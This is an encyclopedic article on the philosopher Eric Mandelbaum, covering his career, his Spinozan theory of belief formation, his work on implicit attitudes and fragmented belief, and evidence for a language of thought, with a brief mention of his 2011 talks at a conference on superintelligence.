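# Eric Mandelbaum: career, work on belief and the language of thought, and its bearing on AI

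## Training, posts and collaborators

Eric Mandelbaum is a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Baruch College and the Graduate Center, both parts of the City University of New York (CUNY). Throughout his work, he asks how people come to believe things and what thoughts consist of. The second question is about what structure a mind must have for someone to think that the bus is late and conclude that she had better walk.

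Mandelbaum holds that having a thought is enough to believe it, and that rejecting it takes a further, effortful step. He also holds that much of our thinking uses a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine by rules, as words do in a sentence. He developed much of this with Jake Quilty-Dunn and Nicolas Porot, both former doctoral students of his. The same interests have led him to write about neural networks and the prospects for copying a whole brain in software.

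### Salt, pepper and birds

A mental representation is a mental state that stands for something and that mental processes operate on. Someone who thinks about salt, for example, has a mental state that stands for salt. Philosophers often write the name of such a state in capitals, as SALT, to distinguish it from the English word and from the substance.

When an English speaker hears "salt", the concept PEPPER will probably come to mind too. This is an association, a link by which activating one idea activates another, and it is usually explained by how often people have met the two together. But a person whose mind has moved from SALT to PEPPER has not yet thought anything about salt and pepper that could be right or wrong, such as that they belong on the same table or that one of them is a mineral.

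Thinking that birds fly is different from associating SALT with PEPPER. The ideas BIRDS and FLY may well be associated too, but the thinker has also combined them to ascribe flying to birds. What she thinks is a proposition, which is what a complete sentence says and which can be true or false. Penguins count against it, and if she also thinks that robins are birds, she can conclude that robins fly. The link between SALT and PEPPER can only be stronger or weaker, so nothing counts against it in this way and no conclusion follows from it.

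In *Belief*, a 2025 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Mandelbaum and Ballarini define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that Jakarta is bigger than a breadbox. They explain that the standard classification treats belief as a relation between a thinker and a proposition. Hope and doubt are relations of the same general kind, so one person can believe that it will rain while another doubts it and a third hopes for it.

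Format is the way a representation is built. A sentence about a flying bird and a photograph of one carry some of the same information, but the sentence has separate parts for the bird and for the flying, and the photograph does not. No piece of the photograph could be reused to represent flying in general. Quilty-Dunn (2017), in *Syntax and Semantics of Perceptual Representation*, called image-like formats "iconic" and language-like ones "discursive", and argued that human perception produces both. Whether there is a language of thought is largely a question about format, because one can agree that minds are full of representations and still deny that any of them are built like sentences.

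### From Chapel Hill to Baruch

Mandelbaum received his doctorate in philosophy from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2010. Jesse Prinz directed the dissertation, and the other committee members were Fred Dretske, William Lycan, Joshua Knobe and Ram Neta. Mandelbaum argued in the dissertation that nobody can entertain a proposition without believing it.

In his philosophy dissertation, *The Architecture of Belief*, Mandelbaum (2010) described his project as empirical theory construction. He granted that it might not count as psychology, since he ran no experiments, or as philosophy, since the theories were about how human cognition in fact works. He was happy to call it cognitive science. His argument was abductive, in that he asked readers to accept the theory because it would explain a lot, including findings that seemed unrelated to belief. He also expected that his proposal,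 like every other proposal about the architecture of the mind, "will probably turn out to be false", though he thought it closer to the truth than its rivals. Much of his later work has the same form, except that he now helps to run some of the experiments.

The main source for the posts that followed is his Baruch College faculty page, *Eric Mandelbaum*. He went first to Oxford as a James Martin Fellow, attached to the Faculty of Philosophy, St Catherine's College, the Institute of Science and Religion, the Oxford Martin 21st Century School and the Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the last of these in 2005 and, according to its *FHI Final Report*, staffed it with researchers from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and other fields. It became one of the first academic centres for work on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence, and it closed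 in 2024.

In January 2011, while still at Oxford, Mandelbaum won a postdoctoral fellowship from Harvard's Mind/Brain/Behavior program, but he deferred it until August 2012. He spent 2011–12 at Yale on a New Faculty Fellowship from the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of 30 awarded across all disciplines. The ACLS funding would have lasted two years, but he used only one. The Harvard fellowship was also meant to last several years, with no teaching, but he left after 2012–13 to join Baruch. He has been at CUNY since 2013.

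An undated speaker biography from CUNY BASP lists him as an associate professor. He is now the Ruth Printz O'Hara '52 Professor, with appointments in philosophy at Baruch and in philosophy and psychology at the Graduate Center, where he directs the Cognitive Science Program. He also lists a visiting post at Princeton for 2026–27, as Laurance S. Rockefeller Visiting Professor for Distinguished Teaching, shared between the University Center for Human Values and the philosophy department.

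He has several times taught graduate seminars with Ned Block, a philosopher of mind at New York University. In the course announced in *Mind & Language Spring 2025* (Block and Mandelbaum 2025), a different philosopher or psychologist came nearly every week to answer questions for three hours, with no prepared talk. The guests included the developmental psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, the philosopher David Chalmers, and Quilty-Dunn. On his own, he has taught a course he named "Doxastic Cartography", an attempt to map which theories of belief actually conflict, and another on the study of ignorance.

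### The Oxford talks of January 2011

His faculty page lists two talks from his Oxford period with "superintelligence" in the title. On January 16, 2011, he gave a conference introduction called "Past and Future of Superintelligence". On January 17, he spoke on "Motivation and Superintelligence" in a session on the intelligence explosion, the idea that machines able to improve themselves might quickly surpass human intelligence. In the two days before that, he sat on a panel about non-standard concepts of intelligence and took part in a symposium on the philosopher Tim Bayne's work on the unity of consciousness.

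The dates fit the Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*, which ran from January 14 to 17 at St Catherine's College and Jesus College. Its organizers asked what holds our experiences together, what forms intelligence can take, and how to create effective collective or artificial intelligence. Mandelbaum's listing gives the titles of his talks but does not describe their content. In *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter quoted a few paragraphs of the conference report. They do not mention Mandelbaum, but they cover talks by Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Jürgen Schmidhuber and others, including Bryce Huebner, a friend whom Mandelbaum had thanked in his dissertation for reading nearly everything he had written.

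Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, polled the conference participants on the day of Mandelbaum's introduction and got 35 forms back, a response rate of about 41%. The median answer put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 50% by 2050. Asked how much the first such machine would resemble a brain, 32 people answered. Of these, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as a whole brain emulation (a working copy of a brain in software), 12 expected a design substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 expected something wholly artificial. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that this was an informal poll of a self-selected group, and because the forms were anonymous, they don't show Mandelbaum's own opinion. Still, a fair number of people at the conference took brain emulation seriously, and it was the subject of Mandelbaum's first journal article squarely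 on a question about AI, published eleven years later, in 2022, going by the titles in his publication list.

### The people he works with

Jake Quilty-Dunn was a doctoral student at CUNY when he and Mandelbaum published their first joint article in 2015. It was about believing without reason, and its subtitle was advice to liberals not to watch Fox News. He finished his doctorate in 2017, with Prinz and Mandelbaum as his advisors. In his dissertation, he argued that perceptual systems produce several types of representation, including some of the type used in thought, and that our perception of objects is already propositional and composed of concepts. If so, perception can't be distinguished from thought by saying that one uses pictures and the other uses sentences. Quilty-Dunn instead distinguished them by how far a process is sealed off from the rest of what a person knows and how far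 the stimulus controls it. According to his Rutgers page, *Jake Quilty-Dunn*, he then spent three years as a postdoc at Oxford and was an assistant professor at Washington University in St. Louis from 2020 to 2023. He is now an associate professor at Rutgers, in the philosophy department and the Center for Cognitive Science.

Nicolas Porot studied the same subject in animals. Mandelbaum was his sole advisor for the doctorate he completed at CUNY in 2019. Porot (2019), in *Some Non-Human Languages of Thought*, noted that the best-known arguments for a language of thought fail for other species, and looked for better evidence. He found some in honeybees, which can put numbers in order, including zero. He found more in experiments suggesting that chimpanzees, olive baboons and an African grey parrot can reason by elimination, inferring that food is in one of two cups because it isn't in the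 other. He concluded that there may be many languages of thought, some much simpler than ours. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists him as an assistant professor at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Morocco.

The three of them wrote "The Best Game in Town", the article that did most to revive discussion of the language of thought. Two of them trained with the third, so they did not reach their shared view independently, though each brought evidence from his own field.

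Most of the other regular collaborators are psychologists with laboratories. Benedek Kurdi was the lead author of a 2025 article with Mandelbaum that tested whether implicit attitudes, which are evaluations measured indirectly, for example by reaction times, respond to the word "not". Yarrow Dunham co-wrote that article and also worked with Kurdi and Mandelbaum on a letter setting out open questions about languages of thought. The letter, *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought* (Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues, 2022), lists both Dunham and Kurdi at Yale's psychology department. Marjorie Rhodes studies children's thinking, and she and Mandelbaum have been looking into how children form beliefs from what they hear, and why people who heard that "all dogs bark" tend to remember hearing that "dogs bark". Raphaël Millière, a philosopher who works on artificial neural networks,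 joined Mandelbaum for the 2025 rewrite of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on associationist theories of thought, which Mandelbaum had written alone in 2015.

Mandelbaum's publication list on PhilPeople shows how his work has changed since his dissertation. Recent items include a memory study in which 1,189 adults were taught statements about an invented social group, and another study with children aged three to eight.

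### Prizes, and two books in progress

The dissertation won two prizes in 2011. Mandelbaum was one of the first three winners of the Cognitive Science Society's Robert J. Glushko Dissertation Prize, which was worth $10,000 and recognized the best dissertations in the cognitive sciences over the previous five years. He was also the first winner of the University of Arizona's Roger N. Shepard Dissertation Award, which covered the previous three years and came with $1,000 and an invitation to give a keynote lecture.

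Mandelbaum received two more awards in 2023. One was the Stanton Prize, a mid-career award that the Society for Philosophy and Psychology gives to a philosopher one year and a psychologist the next. The other was the *Philosopher's Annual* award, which recognized "The Best Game in Town" as one of the ten best philosophy articles published in 2022, though the journal volume is dated 2023. He shares that award equally with his coauthors, Quilty-Dunn and Porot. Mandelbaum gives these descriptions of the awards on the Baruch College page, where he also calls the Stanton the most prestigious prize in his field.

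Mandelbaum has announced two scholarly books, *A Psychofunctional Theory of Belief* for Oxford University Press and *The Divided Mind* for Routledge, but had finished neither as of May 2026. His page dates them 2024 and 2025 and marks both "In Progress". Psychofunctionalism is the view that belief is whatever plays the role that psychological science, rather than common sense, discovers for it. He held a small CUNY research grant under the Oxford book's title as early as 2015–16, and a $6,000 grant for *The Divided Mind* began in 2022. His only published book is an open-access logic textbook for Baruch students, written with J. Rappaport in 2019. Readers who want his whole theory of belief have to piece it together from his dissertation and some fifteen years of articles and handbook chapters, during which he changed his mind on some points.

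## How beliefs are formed, stored and changed

*Thinking is Believing* (Mandelbaum, 2014) argues against the common view that people can consider a claim before deciding whether to believe it. Mandelbaum calls this view the Cartesian theory, after Descartes, who tried to withhold assent from everything he could doubt. On this theory, accepting and rejecting a claim are outcomes of the same process of assessment, and both take effort. Mandelbaum had already argued against the theory in his dissertation, but the article is the standard statement of his alternative.

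The alternative, the Spinozan theory, comes from Spinoza by way of the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. On this theory, anyone who understands the sentence "dogs are made of paper" believes it at once and has to make an effort to reject it. Gilbert took no stand on whether this was a rule of thumb that people could drop when it didn't suit them, but Mandelbaum thinks human minds can't work any other way.

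Mandelbaum treats belief as a matter of degree. Entertaining a claim raises a person's confidence to about the level at which the belief could affect what she does. He also explains negation through rejection. To think that dogs are not made of paper, she must first think that they are, and then reject it. The first belief may survive in a weaker form, so the theory implies, and Mandelbaum accepts, that people hold a great many contradictory beliefs.

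An obvious objection is that we know we don't believe this about dogs. Mandelbaum replies that beliefs are unconscious, that introspection reveals only our judgments, and that we learn what we believe largely by observing our own behavior. A half-second belief about paper dogs produces very little behavior to observe. He guesses that someone who had just entertained "all dogs carry deadly viruses" would sweat slightly on meeting a dog, whatever she said she believed. The reply is coherent, but it means that asking people what they believe can't settle the matter.

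### Interrupting people as they read

The Cartesian and Spinozan theories predict the same result when people have time to finish assessing a claim, but different results when something interrupts them. The Cartesian theory predicts that an interruption will leave people undecided about true and false claims alike. The Spinozan theory predicts that people will already have accepted the claim by then, so the interruption should impair only rejection.

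Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this on 35 students who thought they were learning Hopi vocabulary. The students saw 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", whose first noun was always a nonsense word. Each sentence stayed on the screen for eight seconds. After a pause, a signal word, "true" or "false", usually appeared for three seconds. Twelve of the sentences were test items. On four of those, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after the signal word, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later the students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?"

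| Sentence | Correct, no tone | Correct, with tone | Mistaken for the opposite, no tone | Mistaken for the opposite, with tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 55% | 58% | 22% | 17% |
| False | 55% | 35% | 21% | 33% |

The tone hurt memory for false sentences but not for true ones, as the Spinozan theory predicts. Simple forgetting doesn't explain this, because the tone barely changed how often students mistook a sentence for one they had never seen, and when they misjudged sentences that really were new, they called them false more often than true.

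The effect is smaller than Mandelbaum's summary suggests, though. He writes that interrupted participants consistently encoded false statements as true, but they called them true only a third of the time and correctly called them false slightly more often. Each student contributed just two interrupted false sentences, and the rise in false sentences called true, from 21% without interruption to 33% with it, fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). The drop in correct answers met that threshold (p = 0.028 for the difference between true and false sentences).

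A later experiment by Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone is more relevant to whether these states are beliefs, because participants had to use what they had read. They read crime reports in which false details appeared in red, then recommended a prison sentence of up to 20 years. People who could concentrate recommended about 6 years when the false details were mitigating and 7 when they were incriminating. People who also had to watch for the digit 5 in a moving row of numbers recommended about 5 and 11 years respectively, so they had reasoned from details that the experimenters had labelled as false.

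### Evidence on the other side

In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov found that the effect depends on whether a statement is informative when false. They showed people faces with statements attached, said whether each statement was true of that person, and interrupted some of the trials with a tone. The tone again led people to remember false statements as true when learning that the statement was false told them little, as with "this person walks barefoot to work". It did not particularly impair memory for falsehoods that were more informative, such as "this person owns a television".

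Mandelbaum gave two answers. The first was that people can't tell whether a claim would be informative if false until they have understood it, so informativeness can't determine whether they believe it at first. This seems right, but the conclusion he quotes from Hasson and his colleagues concerns how people encode falsity, which could happen a moment later. The second was that students wonder whether a person without a television is poor, or a professor, or lives in the woods, and people remember what they have thought about. That is plausible too, but the extra thinking presumably takes effort, and the tone was meant to use up effort. If mild surprise is enough for people to reject a claim despite an interruption, rejection is harder to disrupt than Gilbert's results had suggested.

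In 2017, Chris Street and Alan Kingstone raised a different worry, that interrupted people may be undecided and, when forced to choose, guess "true" because most of what they hear is true. In their experiment, the bias disappeared once people could answer that they were unsure. Gilbert's students had a "no information" button, but it meant that the computer had not shown whether the sentence was true, so they had no good way to express doubt.

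In *Belief: Dumb, Cold, and Cynical*, Porot and Mandelbaum (2025) reply that such arguments usually compare Gilbert's results with studies that put no mental load on participants, although load is supposed to be what stops people from rejecting a claim. They also cite work by Erik Asp, still under review when they wrote, in which mistaking a false sentence for a true one produced a different skin response from the opposite mistake. A direct test would interrupt participants, as Gilbert did, while giving them Street and Kingstone's "unsure" button.

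Porot and Mandelbaum also cite as support the finding that repetition makes people rate claims as truer, even "The Earth is a perfect square". This fits the Spinozan theory, but a Cartesian can say that familiar sentences are easier to process and that people mistake this ease for truth. Porot and Mandelbaum's point about fact checks is more distinctive. A "false" tag works better after a headline than alongside it. They attribute this to startling headlines using up the attention that rejection needs.

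Ruth Mayo (2024), in *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle With Disinformation*, reviewed evidence that people also reject information spontaneously. Porot and Mandelbaum agree that people who expect to be misled reject claims quickly. Researchers still disagree about whether even these people believe the claim for an instant first, which is much harder to measure.

The theory has also become simpler. In 2014, Mandelbaum attributed accepting and rejecting to two systems. He and Porot now suggest that there may be no mechanism for acceptance, because a sentence in the language of thought counts as accepted unless something marks it otherwise. Gilbert and his colleagues had compared this to a library that tags only its fiction, so that a new novel looks like nonfiction until someone reads it. Mandelbaum restated the theory with Griffin Pion and E. Schwartz in a chapter for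 the *Oxford Handbook of the Cognitive Science of Belief*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry cites that chapter for the theory's current position that people can accept several claims at once without attending to them but reject claims one at a time, using attention and working memory.

### Are implicit biases beliefs?

Someone can sincerely say that two groups of people are equally good and still be slower to pair one of them with pleasant words. For years the usual explanation was that the implicit attitudes behind this delay are associations, like the one between salt and pepper. Mandelbaum argued in the journal *Noûs* in 2016 that they are beliefs with propositional structure.

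Mandelbaum's argument depends on how associations change. You can weaken the link between salt and pepper by repeatedly presenting one without the other, or by pairing salt with something new. Giving someone a good reason to think that salt and pepper don't belong together shouldn't change the link. So if logic or evidence alone shifts an implicit attitude, the attitude can't be a mere association.

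Mandelbaum found published experiments in which implicit attitudes seemed to depend on reasoning. In one, by Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues, people learned that someone they disliked also disliked a third person. Their implicit attitudes toward the third person were better than toward someone the disliked person liked, as if they had reasoned that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. Association alone should have made attitudes toward the third person worse, because she was linked with both a disliked person and that person's dislike. In another experiment, by Pablo Briñol and colleagues, people read either strong or weak arguments for hiring more Black professors. Both sets of arguments paired the same ideas, but the strong ones improved implicit attitudes more.

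Neil Levy, who had written a chapter with Mandelbaum on whether people can choose their beliefs, agreed that implicit attitudes have some propositional structure. But he thought they respond to evidence and enter into inferences too unevenly to be beliefs, and called them "patchy endorsements". Mandelbaum could answer that, on his view, ordinary beliefs are patchy too. But the more patchiness he allows, the less it means to call implicit attitudes beliefs.

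Alex Madva's objection is easier to test. A belief should be sensitive to the logical form of a person's thoughts, so that "she is cruel" and "she is not cruel" have different effects. Madva argued that implicit attitudes often depend on which ideas occur together and not on the words that connect them. If so, hearing that someone is not cruel could worsen your implicit attitude toward her, because it links her with cruelty.

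The 2025 study by Kurdi, Weinreich, Dunham and Mandelbaum examined negation by comparing bipolar adjectives, which have a ready opposite, with unipolar ones, which don't. A person who hears "not sour" can think "sweet" and form an association with that, but when an adjective has no ready opposite, she has to process the "not" itself. Mandelbaum had noticed a similar contrast in *Thinking is Believing*, where he reported that people overcome the innuendo "Audrey is not sour" more easily than "Audrey did not rob Toys R Us". According to the study's title, as Baruch College lists it, "logical operations shape the formation of implicit attitudes". This counts against the view that implicit attitudes reflect only which ideas occur together. It doesn't settle Levy's question, because an attitude could respond to "not" and still play no part in most of a person's reasoning.

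### What a belief is

All of this depends on what counts as a belief. As a psychofunctionalist, Mandelbaum leaves that for psychologists to discover, much as chemists discovered what gold is. But he insists that beliefs combine with desires to cause behaviour and serve as premises in reasoning, which is why the prison-sentence experiment is so useful to him.

Mandelbaum's example in *Thinking is Believing* is Fred, a thin man who thinks he sees a beer gut whenever he looks down. His friends assure him that he has none, and he trusts them. He now says sincerely that he has no beer gut, but he still turns sideways at mirrors, buys baggy shirts and hesitates over the fried chicken. Mandelbaum says that Fred believes both that he has a beer gut and that he doesn't. The first belief is stronger, partly because he sees his stomach every day and rarely discusses it with his friends.

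Eric Schwitzgebel, the best-known defender of dispositionalism, would describe Fred differently. In his view, believing something means fitting a pattern of acting, reacting and feeling, just as being extraverted does. Fred partly fits the pattern for believing that he has a beer gut and partly fits the pattern for believing that he doesn't. There doesn't have to be a further fact about which he really believes, just as there doesn't have to be one about whether someone who loves parties and dreads phone calls is really an extravert.

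Mandelbaum objected in 2014 that it is unclear how a disposition could directly cause anything, and that Schwitzgebel's account can't make sense of results like Gilbert's. In "Against Dispositionalism" (2018), he and Quilty-Dunn argue instead that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that psychological generalizations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine which relation it is. This view has the advantage of giving psychologists something to look for. But Schwitzgebel can grant that something inside Fred makes him flinch at mirrors and still deny that it should be called a "belief".

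In his dissertation, *How Beliefs are like Colors*, Devin Sanchez Curry separates the beliefs that people attribute to one another in everyday life from the states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs, and gives a dispositional account of the first. If Curry is right, Schwitzgebel could be largely correct about the first and Mandelbaum about the second, though Mandelbaum himself assumes that the two are close enough to treat as one.

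### Many stores

Joseph Bendaña and Mandelbaum argued in 2021 that people keep their beliefs in many separate fragments, which could explain how someone can hold two contradictory beliefs for years. Philosophers have often pictured beliefs as a single web, in which a change anywhere can spread everywhere. In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's view, changing a belief in one fragment need not change anything in another, even where logic requires it, and a person may hold copies of the same belief in several fragments.

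In a well-known example, the philosopher David Lewis described three beliefs he had held about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different parts of this inconsistent set on different occasions, so he didn't notice the inconsistency at first, but he corrected it when he did.

Fragmentation fits the Spinozan theory, which implies that people hold many contradictory beliefs, because it allows those beliefs to be stored separately. It could also explain why someone who has accepted a correction repeats the original mistake in a different setting. But a theorist can explain any inconsistency after the fact by adding another fragment. To make fragmentation testable, researchers need an independent way to tell fragments apart, such as predicting which cues will bring up which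 belief.

*The Science of Belief*, a survey by Porot and Mandelbaum first published in 2020, combines automatic acceptance and fragmented storage with two ways of changing beliefs. One mostly follows the evidence. The other, which Mandelbaum had argued for a year earlier, protects the beliefs people care about most.

### Beliefs that people protect

Bayes' rule gives how confident you should be in a claim after seeing new evidence. Suppose Ana is 80% sure that a senator is honest, and then reads that he hid a payment. She thinks the chance of such a report is 20% if he is honest and 60% if he is crooked. She multiplies each chance by her earlier confidence in that case, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for honest and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for crooked. Her new confidence that he is honest should be 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or about 57%.

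Ben starts out only 30% sure that the senator is honest. If he gives the report the same chances as Ana does, he should drop to 12.5%. They still disagree, but both have moved in the same direction. In belief polarization, they would move apart. For example, Ben might drop to 12.5% while Ana rises to 90% after reading the same report. Bayes' rule doesn't allow Ana's rise, given the chances she gave the report.

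Mandelbaum argued in 2019 that people strengthen a belief when evidence threatens it, if the belief is central to how they see themselves. He called the mechanism responsible the "psychological immune system", a term he borrowed from Gilbert. One of the clearest cases is a 1975 study by C. Daniel Batson, who showed churchgoing teenagers a fabricated article claiming that scrolls exposed the resurrection as a hoax. Among those who believed that Jesus was divine and accepted the article as genuine, faith grew stronger.

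Mandelbaum doesn't think all belief works like this. Porot and Mandelbaum say that people readily give up the belief that the Amazon is the longest river when they see evidence for the Nile, and that much of our updating may be close to Bayesian. They also cite a study of 86 countries in which partisanship was highest just before elections, by 6 percentage points on average, even though voters then have the most information about both sides. This study is weaker support, because campaigns exist to stir up loyalty and someone can feel closer to a party without changing her mind about any fact.

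Bayesians reply that divergence can be rational. Alan Jern and his colleagues showed in 2014 that two people who follow Bayes' rule can move in opposite directions on the same evidence if they have different background beliefs. Suppose Ana is 80% confident that the senator is honest, but thinks that the newspaper mostly smears honest reformers. She might then give the report a 45% chance of appearing if he is honest and a 20% chance if he is crooked. After reading it, her confidence that he is honest rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04), or 90%. Thomas Kelly adds that people look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence, so they often find real ones and end up with different evidence from their opponents. Kevin Dorst argues that when evidence is ambiguous, even polarization that people can predict may be rational.

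Porot and Mandelbaum accept that such models can cover people who attend selectively to evidence that favors their beliefs. They say the models leave out cases like Batson's, in which people accept that the evidence counts against their belief and then believe it more strongly. A Bayesian model might still fit these cases if the believers expected in advance that their faith would face this sort of trial. Researchers could test this by asking people beforehand how likely a given piece of evidence would be if their belief were true, and how likely if it were false. They could then check whether any later rise in confidence follows from those answers or whether people found a reason for it afterwards.

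## The case for a language of thought

Mandelbaum's theory of belief assumes that the mind contains sentences. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave that idea its modern form in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. He thought he was just stating what psychologists already took for granted when they explained vision or learning as operations on mental symbols. In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Porot and Mandelbaum (2025) say that the language is more like the notation of logic or a computer's machine language than like Spanish, and that most thinking consists of inferences from one of its sentences to another.

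Fodor's argument from productivity starts from people's ability to have entirely new thoughts, such as wondering how much citrus fruit Antarctic research stations receive each year. There also seems to be no longest thought. Someone who can think that Jo went to the store and then to the park can always add another trip. A person has only finitely many concepts, so she must have rules for combining them that she can apply repeatedly. The argument's weak point is that nobody lives long enough to have infinitely many thoughts. Fodor had to say that people's underlying capacity (their competence) is unlimited and that memory and lifespan limit only what they do with it (their performance), which a critic can deny.

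The argument from systematicity, which Fodor set out with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, avoids that problem. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise, and the same goes for almost any relation. This would be a strange coincidence if thoughts had no parts, but it makes sense if both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. The evidence comes mostly from speech and introspection, though, so it reveals little about animals or babies. The argument also doesn't show that thoughts are structured like sentences in particular. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has argued that maps combine reusable parts too, and a map that can show the church north of the school can also show the school north of the church.

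### Steps that follow from form

If thoughts have ordered parts, the order could help explain how one thought leads to another. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Inferential Transitions*, consider someone who thinks that it is raining, and that if it is raining the streets are wet, and who then concludes that the streets are wet. An association could lead her from any thought to any other, even from Donald Trump's presidency to the eventual explosion of the sun. In an inference, the form of her thoughts determines the conclusion, so "P" and "if P then Q" lead to "Q" whatever P and Q are about.

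A thinker can't infer Q from her premises by consulting a rule. If she needed a further thought telling her that the premises support Q, she would need another telling her to apply that thought, and so on forever, as Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose instead that some rules are part of the mind's architecture. Whenever someone has thoughts of the right form, her mind produces the conclusion unless something below the level of beliefs and desires interferes, such as a memory limit or a blow to the head, so disliking the conclusion isn't enough to stop it. They call this kind of step a bare inferential transition. If the thinker is also disposed to endorse the step, it is a rich inferential transition, which is closer to what most philosophers mean by reasoning.

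Their best evidence is an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, who showed people a sentence of the form "if P then Q" for two and a half seconds and then flashed P too briefly for them to notice it. This made Q easier to process. Flashing Q did not make P easier to process, although the sentence had brought both ideas to mind and a simple association should work in both directions.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account implies that moving from "apples are red" to "apples are colored" is an inference only if the thinker also has the thought that red things are colored. Otherwise it is an association, which should weaken when the person meets one idea without the other, and researchers could test that. Counting people's logical mistakes can't refute the account, because it allows that someone may have a rule built in yet follow it only a small part of the time. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition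 of Inferential Transitions*, thinks that typical conscious reasoning also requires some appreciation that the conclusion follows, and argues that this appreciation is a kind of feeling.

### Six properties

In *The best game in town* (2023), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum mostly set Fodor's two arguments aside and looked for evidence of sentence-like thought in experimental results. They list six properties of a language of thought. The journal printed their article with 30 commentaries and a reply.

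| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Removing one part leaves the others intact | Delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and "pink" remains |
| Role-filler independence | Parts and roles stay the same however they combine | JOHN is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" |
| Predicate–argument structure | One part ascribes something to another, so the whole can be true or false | "John smokes" |
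| Logical operators | Symbols such as NOT, AND, OR and IF | NOT does the same job in "it isn't raining" and "it isn't Tuesday" |
| Inferential promiscuity | Thoughts can serve as premises automatically, without spoken language | "The coffee is gone" and "if it's gone, stop at the store" lead to "stop at the store" |
| Abstract conceptual content | A symbol can stand for a category without sensory detail | BOTTLE, with no particular shape or color |

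According to the hypothesis, these properties tend to occur together, so finding some of them makes it likelier that the rest are present. They are not meant as a definition, since a language of thought could lack some of them and a map might have one or two. Because the properties are expected to cluster, the hypothesis can be used to make predictions. For example, evidence that people store color separately from shape is very different from evidence that they represent bottles in general, and without the hypothesis there would be little reason to expect the same representations to do both.

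Defenders of Fodor's hypothesis used to call it the only game in town. They argued that a mind can compute only if its representations have structure, and they more or less equated having structure with being a language of thought. But mental images have structure too, since people can rotate them and scan across them. Once the hypothesis requires more than structure, it has real competitors, and its defenders have to show case by case that it explains the data better. This is why Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call it the "best" game in town rather than the only one. They accept that minds also use images and associations. They concentrated on vision, infants, animals and snap judgments, including the implicit attitudes discussed earlier, because sentence-like thought seems least likely there.

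### Learning what a wudsy is

Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman taught adults invented words by example. A "wudsy" might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. In 2016 they compared people's answers with those of computer models that searched for simple rules to fit the examples. Each model had a different set of basic symbols.

The choice of symbols affects which concepts are easy to learn. Every other connective can be built from NAND ("not both"), but expressing "blue or green" takes three NANDs and only one OR. Models that only compared new objects with stored examples did poorly. Models with a single connective did better, models with the full set did better still, and the best also had quantifiers such as "all" and "some". More powerful quantifiers brought no further improvement, so expressive power alone doesn't explain why the best models did better.

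Quilty-Dunn and colleagues see all the hallmarks of a language of thought here, and the case for logical operators is the most direct. But a model can match people's answers without working the way they do, and adults might solve such puzzles by talking to themselves in English. *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (Lupyan, 2023) points out that the colors and shapes were easy to name, and that people's success with simple rules depends heavily on whether they can name the features. Piantadosi himself later argued that people need not start with AND and OR, because they could learn them.

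A related study of geometry is more informative about what people store. Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues devised a small language for describing shapes. The complexity of a shape's description in that language predicted how long people took to memorize the shape and how long they later took to recognize it, as one would expect if they were storing something like the description.

### Keeping track of objects

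When a bird flies behind a tree and out the other side, you see one bird. Psychologists explain this with object files, temporary records in the visual system that track individual objects and hold information about them.

In a standard experiment, a picture or word appears briefly on each of two shapes. The shapes then move, and a picture or word appears on one of them. People identify it faster if it appeared on the same shape earlier. Robert Gordon and David Irwin found the same benefit when a shape first showed a picture of an apple and then the word "apple", which suggests that people store the content in an abstract form. They found no benefit when the two items were only associated, such as bread and butter.

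People also lose the contents of an object file piece by piece. They may remember that a book was open and forget its color, or give one object's color to another. This is evidence for discrete constituents and role-filler independence, and would be hard to explain if the file were a picture in which the same patch represents both shape and color. Some of these effects persist when people repeat words to stop themselves from naming what they see. The evidence for predicate–argument structure is that the visual system uses some properties, such as position, to track an object and merely records others. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues compare this to the difference between "that red object" and "that object is red". They know of no research on whether object files contain logical operators.

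The main rival view, held by the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, is that object files are image-like. Ned Block, Mandelbaum's teaching partner, accepts sentence-like representations in visual memory but thinks that perception itself represents objects with images. Much of the evidence about forgetting and swapping comes from studies of memory, so it doesn't count against Block. Mandelbaum and his coauthors reply that the same files are used to track moving objects, which is plainly visual, but add that they could settle for a claim about visual memory.

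### Reasoning by exclusion

In Josep Call's two-cup task, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and then shows that one of them is empty. Many animals, and children as young as two, choose the other cup. They may be reasoning "A or B, not A, so B", which would require logical operators and inferential promiscuity. But Shilpa Mody and Carey noticed that the animals and children could instead have two unconnected thoughts, "maybe it's in A" and "maybe it's in B", and drop the first when they see that A is empty.

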